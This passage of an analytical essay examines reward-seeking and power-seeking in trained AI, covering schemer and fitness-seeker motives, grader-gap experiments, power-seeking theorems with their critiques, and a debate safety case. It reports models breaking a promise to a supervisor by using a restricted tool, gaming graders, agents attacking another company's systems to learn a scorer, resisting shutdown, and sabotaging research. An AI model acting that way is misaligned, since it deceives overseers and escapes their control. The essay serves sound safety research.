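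Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to analyse them. Their datasets also missed a small fraction of the activity. Even if their account of what the agents they studied did is accurate, any conclusion about motive depends on written reasoning, which is ambiguous.

### Why one behaviour fits several motives

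More examples of the same cheating would not resolve the ambiguity, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why. The model in question asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that get those same patterns selected in training, so that they still influence the AI in deployment. It identifies three main families:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as reward.
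- Schemers want selection as a means to power, which they can use for almost any long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happen to work well in training, such as storing test answers and flattering users.

At their best, all three behave the same way in training, and game the tests whenever that increases their reward. In deployment they can differ sharply. A schemer may try to disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a competent strategy very different from anything it did in training.

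Reward is also only one of several things a fitness-seeker could want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that wants reward over the whole episode from one that wants the return credited to its current action. The two behave identically if training gives a single reward at the end, as is usual for language models, but can behave differently if rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 5 one step later, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The return is 3 if it acts now and 2.5 if it waits, so an agent that wants return takes the 3, while one that wants the largest total reward waits for the 5.

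Redwood Research also describes agents that want to remain influential in deployment, even at the expense of reward. It suggests that schemers may be less likely than fitness-seekers, because scheming requires an extra step of reasoning about long-term goals. That step may fade during training if it never affects behaviour. This is a plausible guess rather than a measured result.

The behavioural selection model's author says it omits how reflection might change an AI's motives, and that this could turn out to be the most important influence. The claim that the three families behave alike also assumes that each produces the behaviour training selects for most strongly, and that only one such behaviour exists. Real training may stop long before it produces that behaviour, and the families could then still behave differently.

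### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experiment can separate some of these motives by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Unlike Turner's definition, this one requires the model to represent the grader.

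Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that present a belief about the grader's preferences as fact. They did not simply state these preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

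Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show that it pursues reward. Suppose the documents say that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them. It might be doing so to get the grader's approval, but it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or be using them only because it has read so much about them.

The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs, and set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure:

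grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature, such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite, in this case using ordinary loops. The first term is how often a model uses f if it believes that the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The second is how often it uses f if it believes the reverse. If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed the other authority, the gap would be negative. If the documents only made comprehensions more salient, both copies of the model would use them more, and the gap would stay near zero.

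In checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training, the average grader gap on coding style grew during training. The corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model's growing responsiveness was mostly specific to graders rather than a general tendency to obey anyone with a preference.

Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

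| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 9 per cent is arguably more relevant to Turner's test than its 87 per cent. In the version with the honest grader, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, according to the documents, but the model usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. It seems to have chosen reward over task completion, although it might also have some inclination to keep promises. Reward is the more likely explanation because the model broke the same promise so often when it believed the grader rewarded completion.

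Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level, while the late checkpoint stayed near its original level when the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make any model more honest, whatever they say the grader rewards. The gap between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

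They also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which they had trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had a mean grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, in which Redwood thought the hacking was less deeply ingrained.

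Hacking and reward-seeking need not occur together. Højmark and colleagues point out in the companion post that a model could learn to add a command that skips difficult tests without thinking about its grader. A reward-seeker could also behave well if it believed its grader rewarded good work.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its estimate of what the grader will reward. They come mostly from one developer's training run, and the trend varied between evaluations. They also come from checkpoints taken before safety training, not from the o3 that OpenAI released.

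The experiments don't satisfy Turner's first prediction either. The o3 run counts as standard training, but the experiments don't establish that the model would choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse settings, or test whether it would try to influence the reward signal. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, and a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4, which gets the reward without completing the task, but it doesn't tamper with anything. The researchers also say they picked their example transcripts selectively.

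### Reward for its own sake

The grader gap can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Both act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards when one is present. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by convincing the model that nobody will retrain it, deploy it or make any other decision based on the score. A model that values reward for its own sake would still follow the grader, but the other would have no reason to.

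Redwood Research describes a more direct experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training in an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In idealised form, the motives predict different results:

| Motive | New belief about what the grader rewards | Score has no later consequences | Honest offer of control |
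|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour stays the same | Continues the task |
| Habits from training | Little change | Little change | Unlikely to exploit the offer |
| Reward for its own sake | Follows the new belief | Still follows the grader | Maximises its reward |
| Reward as a means | Follows the new belief | Stops following the grader | Declines if taking control would threaten its goal |

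The honest test works only if the model believes the offer. A model that values reward might decline the offer because it expects the developers to interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If developers repeatedly trained models to pass such tests, the models might learn to distrust the offers instead of losing interest in reward. An agent that wants influence in deployment could pass from the start, because the developers might not deploy it if it misbehaved.

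Declining the offer is therefore only weak evidence of good motives, while taking control and maximising the reward is much stronger evidence of a bad one. Fine-tuning the model on documents about honest offers might make the test more informative, because it could change the model's expectations without relying on the developers' word during the test.

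## What arguments from optimal policies show about trained systems

In experiments on graders and promises, researchers examine policies that training has produced. Others predict how trained systems will behave without examining any. They show that optimal policies do X and conclude that, because training optimises, trained systems will do X.

### The missing premises

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel and normally delivers 100 in a shift. In one shift out of 1,000, someone comes to switch it off halfway through, and it can deliver the other 50 parcels only by blocking the switch. The optimal policy blocks the switch. To conclude that a trained robot will do the same, we need four more premises:

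- The optimum is reachable. The network must be able to represent a policy that blocks the switch, and the robot must sometimes try blocking it during training.
- Training gets near the optimum. The convergence theorems guarantee this only under conditions that large networks seldom meet, and some of them allow for more steps than anyone could run.
- Nearly optimal policies also block the switch.
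- The behaviour carries over to new situations. The robot's return in training doesn't depend on what it would do in another building with a different kind of switch.

The premise about nearly optimal policies is easy to overlook. A robot that never blocks the switch delivers an average of 99.95 parcels per shift, and the optimal robot delivers 100, so a policy can be within 0.05 per cent of the optimum without ever doing X. If a policy fails to do X in a fraction q of episodes and each failure lowers its return by at least g, its average return is at least qg below the optimum. A policy within ε of the optimum can therefore fail to do X in at most a fraction ε/g of episodes. To guarantee that the robot blocks the switch at least half the time, training would have to come within 0.025 parcels of the optimum. The guarantee is strong when the behaviour often matters to the reward, but it becomes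 nearly useless when the behaviour rarely matters.

### Optimised for, optimal for, optimising for

In a discussion of Turner's views, one AI safety researcher observed that people easily lose track of the differences between "optimized for", "optimal for" and "optimizing for". The delivery robot is optimised for parcels if training adjusted it with a parcel reward. It is optimal for parcels if no other policy delivers more. It is optimising for parcels if its network chooses actions because it predicts that they will lead to more deliveries.

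A system can be optimised for a goal, optimal for it or optimising for it without the other two being true. The robot that never blocks its switch is optimised for delivering parcels but not optimal for it. A model that stores the expected answers is optimal for its tests, whether or not anything inside it is optimising for them. A robot that plans its routes with a bad map may be optimising for parcel deliveries and still make very few.

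The researcher who drew the distinction doesn't think people conflated these ideas out of ignorance of the update rule. Some studied ideal agents first because a global optimum is often easier to reason about than a local one. Others expected powerful future systems to be more like optimal agents than like the systems of the time. The most celebrated programs of the mid-2010s were DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and AlphaGo. Both contain a component that searches for high-value actions, so people who expected advanced AI to follow these designs had some reason to picture it as maximising reward.

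The researcher also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that, because the update rule is simple, policy gradients never produce a network that plans.

### Should "optimal policy" have another name?

Turner thinks the field's vocabulary encourages bad inferences. In his own thinking he translates "optimal policy" as "reinforcement-maximizing policy", because "optimal" makes a policy sound good and smart and suggests that the reward function is worth maximising. He also prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", which suggests pleasure. He prefers "policy" to "agent" too, and argues that calling a trained network an agent before anyone knows whether it plans is like a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal". Researchers called policies agents as early as 1995, before deep learning, so the name doesn't reflect any discovery about what such networks compute.

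The sorting example supports him. A reward-maximising policy can write programs that don't sort, and this sounds paradoxical only when we call the policy "optimal".

One critic called the proposal needlessly pedantic and a losing fight. The critic compared it to telling biologists not to say "matrix" because mathematicians use the word for an array of numbers, and added that "policy" can't always replace "agent", since several agents in one environment may share a policy. Turner answered that he wasn't demanding the field change, and that in his experience anyone could start saying "policy" without causing confusion.

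The word "reinforcement" also has problems. In behaviourist psychology, negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, so the phrase can't replace "negative reward". Another commenter found "reinforcement-maximizing" slightly odd because reinforcement suggests updates, and updates no longer change the policy in question. For example, if a model passes its tests every time and the baseline is its average score, r − b in the REINFORCE formula is zero and the update reinforces nothing. "Reward-maximising policy" would avoid both problems and still drop the praise implied by "optimal". A plainer name might make an argument's missing premises easier to notice, but it wouldn't supply them.

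### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal argument from optimal policies concerns power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as money or staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. They define the power of a state by how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

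POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal policy's expected return from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states it prefers collects the larger of two random rewards, so its power is 2/3. If it could stay in its starting state but had to leave the other after each visit, its power would be about 0.58 for γ near 1.

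These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward is for being off, being off has the most power. The theorems therefore take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and must choose between two separate regions. If the long-run options in the first region include a relabelled copy of those in the second, at least as many reassignments favour the first region as favour the second.

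For example, suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and a room with two places where it can stay, and each of these three outcomes has a different reward. Shutdown is optimal only when it has the highest reward, which happens in a third of the ways to assign the rewards to the outcomes. With 999 places to stay, shutdown is optimal in one in 1,000 assignments.

The same theorem implies that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any particular state, whether that state is shutdown or one exact spot on the floor where a robot could idle. The robot can still pass through that spot, but it tends to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave shutdown once it enters.

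Turner and colleagues limit their results to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. They describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

The theorems therefore show only that optimal policies do X, and only for most reassignments of a reward function. They provide none of the four missing premises. Designers also don't choose among reassignments at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

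### From optimality to retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and chooses outcomes with certain probabilities. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that it chooses an outcome in the set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

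if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Whenever the procedure favours A, applying one fixed permutation to the parameter makes it favour B. So at least as many rearrangements of any parameter favour B as favour A. If n permutations each do this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. The proof pairs every parameter that favours A with n different ones that favour B.

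The example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats items and avoids ghosts. The player can die to a nearby ghost now, or survive and end with either a cherry or an apple. The table assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order. It compares a maximiser, which chooses the best outcome, a minimiser, which chooses the worst, and a satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

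| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of the ghost | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | 50% | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | 50% | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 50% | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 50% | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 0% | Ghost |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 0% | Ghost |

Across the six rows, each of the three rules chooses the ghost a third of the time on average. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the values and not on which outcome has them. These rules choose survival more often because it leads to two of the three outcomes, regardless of how well they maximise. A procedure that always chooses the ghost, whatever the values, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

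Changing the reward can redirect a real learner only toward outcomes it can learn to reach. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room under any reward for items in the game, so changing those rewards can't redirect it to other rooms. But if an algorithm can explore three more rooms and trains a policy that stays in the first room to hold a key, swapping the values of the key and a sword in another room produces a policy that leaves to fetch the sword.

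Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train a system for many tasks. On this view, the reinforcement learning systems of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, rather than because their rewards gave them no incentive to.

Retargetability improves on the claim that training gets near an optimum, because experimenters can test it. They can train the same model on rearranged rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. But training may not pass this test. In the earlier example, where the model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, no rearrangement of the three rewards would make the exploit common within 115 steps. Training that starts from a language model with strong habits may be retargetable among the model's common behaviours but not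 towards its rare ones.

The procedure must also be retargetable over final outcomes, not just actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. In Pac-Man, a player that moves at random soon dies, while one that picks a random final outcome and can reach it usually has to survive long enough to get there. The theorem still gives every rearrangement equal weight, regardless of which rewards designers are likely to use.

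### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that such theorems support fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first two. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

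He finds that the theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly support a claim about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

His most inventive objection replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave once it enters. Suppose there are two places to stay outside Dreamland and 100 states inside it. If all the rewards differ, the best state is in Dreamland in 100 out of 102 cases. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there voluntarily, and designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as nearly the same, but that would mean counting states was never a good guide to what such an agent would do.

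Thorstad is right that the result depends on how states are counted, since it changes when a modeller divides the same machine's inactivity into more states. Retargetability suggests a partial answer. In their analysis of learned policies for Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli rearrange the values of a few items, not the rewards of individual screens. If no reward that designers would use distinguishes one sheep from another, a modeller should count all of Dreamland as one outcome. The conclusion then depends on what rewards designers use and how training responds to them, and theorems about permutations cannot establish either.

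He also argues that a count of permutations reveals little about any actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that describe a criminal, but their number doesn't make it more likely that he could have become one. That likelihood depends on which values his upbringing could easily have produced, and the theorems contain no model of learning.

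Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, connects this objection to training. He distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever functions the model learns to optimise internally, and argues that assuming reinforcement learning teaches a model only the optimal policy for its task confuses the two. His distinction is close to the one between "optimised for" and "optimising for".

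Thorstad's reasons for expecting better values are weaker than his criticism of the theorems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence, it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cancer cure faster. The model refused and gave moral reasons, which Thorstad takes as a sign that language models are much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about behaviour in a long task under reward. The agents in the July 2026 incident attacked another company's systems to learn how a scorer worked. Moral understanding is therefore not enough to establish that a system is safe, even though permutation counts alone don't establish the case for catastrophe.

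### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in an exchange with Turner, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. For example, the optimal policy for a human being, judged by reproductive fitness, is useless for predicting what people do. It would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and someone with that arrangement would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information.

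Turner replied that formal results are easier to get for optimal than for nearly optimal behaviour. He compared his work to calculating how spherical cows roll downhill and then asking which features of real cows matter. He also thought designers should know what happens at the optimum. If a proposal is unsafe there but supposedly safe under realistic training, they should have "a strong story for why".

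Ngo answered that some simplified models worsen people's understanding of a subject. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it wouldn't take over the world. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation. He thought an optimal policy stored in a table was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He suggested that Turner had set the cow's weight to infinity, so the model predicted a black hole at the bottom of the hill.

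Turner agreed that some arguments from optimal policies fail in this way. If the laws of physics granted godhood to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, most optimal agents would do so at once, but no real system would discover the series. He thought shutdown was different because people can already see that an agent achieves most goals better if it keeps running, so a capable system could see this too, even if it was far from optimal.

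Ngo then pointed out that an agent may learn goals very different from the reward function used to train it. Gradient descent might be good at producing networks that follow rules but bad at producing networks that plan. Training on almost any reward could then produce agents that perform well without developing the convergent goals. This directly challenges the shutdown argument, because recognizing that survival would help achieve a goal affects a system's behavior only if the system has that goal and plans for it.

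Turner later conceded that Ngo had been "very right" and that dismissing him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about utility functions inside a system that plans, not about optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, the theorems apply only if a trained network plans, represents the relevant outcomes, and has goals that training could have directed at other outcomes. Showing that training reached a high reward would not establish any of these conditions.

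### What optima are still good for

Optimal policies remain useful for setting limits. If the best policy for a small network passes 70 per cent of its tests, training can't get that network above 70 per cent. The same reasoning can support a safety claim. If even the best possible attacker couldn't escape from a container using a certain set of actions, a trained model with the same actions couldn't either. Such a limit holds for every policy, so it doesn't depend on the four missing premises. But it fails if the analysis leaves out an action that the real system can take.

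Arguments from optimal policies can also help rule out predictions. Turner couldn't say how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. He applies similar reasoning to the claim that a superintelligent AI that only wants paperclips would spare people in order to trade with them. He looks for a policy that would give it more paperclips, such as taking people's resources. If people can find that policy, a superintelligence with the same goal could too.

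An argument from optimal policies applies only to a system that already has the goal and can compare whole policies. Reward during training does not substitute for these conditions. In the box game with a predictor, for example, every update moves the system away from the better policy, even though that policy is obvious to the designers.

Finally, examining the optimal policy can show designers what a reward favours or fails to rule out. If they find that a policy could earn full marks by returning stored answers, they can add hidden tests before training starts. The optimum doesn't predict what training will produce, since an exploit that is rare early in training may stay rare. A good optimum doesn't show that the reward is safe either, because training may stop at a bad policy before reaching it. Turner's demand for an explanation is still reasonable here, and designers who rely on training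 never reaching a known bad optimum should explain what prevents it and how long that will last.

### A safety case that needs an equilibrium

The gap between ideal and trained policies matters in practice when a developer must argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

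The proposed safeguard is debate, a training game in which AI systems argue about an answer and point out each other's mistakes, and a judge rewards the more convincing side. The game is meant to make lying a losing strategy. The sketch makes four main claims: the system has become good at the debate game, good play implies that it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors.

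The claim about good play requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which no debater could gain more than a small amount ε in expected score by switching to any other policy. This is a much stronger condition than updates cancelling out.

A debater's win rate can't show that it has reached this equilibrium. Two copies of the same model debating under symmetrical rules each win half the time on average, however well or badly they argue. A better test would freeze one debater and train new opponents against it from several starting models. If an opponent raised its win rate from 50 to 58 per cent, ε would have to be at least 0.08. If no opponent raised its win rate, that would be some evidence of equilibrium, but only with respect to the strategies those opponents could find.

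If researchers already know a winning argument, they could strengthen the test by giving an opponent hints about it. If the opponent then wins far more often, ordinary training had missed that argument. The best argument may become too rare for training to find, as in the plateaus that Huang and colleagues describe. A capable system might also avoid certain arguments deliberately, like the agent that stays out of the blueberry maze. A long, flat reward curve wouldn't provide the exploration guarantees that the sketch calls for.

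Whether a debater that plays well is also honest depends on how much lying lowers its chance of winning. If an honest answer would raise that chance by at least 20 percentage points whenever the debater lies, a debater within ε = 0.01 of its best score can lie on at most 5 per cent of questions. If the judge can't detect some kinds of lie, telling them doesn't lower the debater's chance of winning, and the bound no longer holds. Researchers could measure the effect of lying by planting false answers to questions whose true answers they know but the judge doesn't. They would need to do this for each kind of question, especially those where a false answer could sabotage research, because an average over easy questions would be very weak evidence about those.

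The sketch relies on continued training for honesty during deployment. Random checks on real work could provide evidence of that honesty. If 1,000 checks found no dishonesty, the developer could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.3 per cent. This assumes the checks catch every lie, the system can't tell which tasks the developer will check, and its behaviour doesn't change afterwards.

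Whether errors are tolerable depends more on the company than on the model. A rate of 0.3 per cent allows 300 dishonest results in 100,000 tasks. To test whether this is acceptable, the company could have a test team insert false results at that rate, wherever they would do the most damage, and see whether its other controls catch them in time. The company might survive 300 scattered errors in minor experiments, but a single false result could cause serious harm if it led the company to release a dangerous system.
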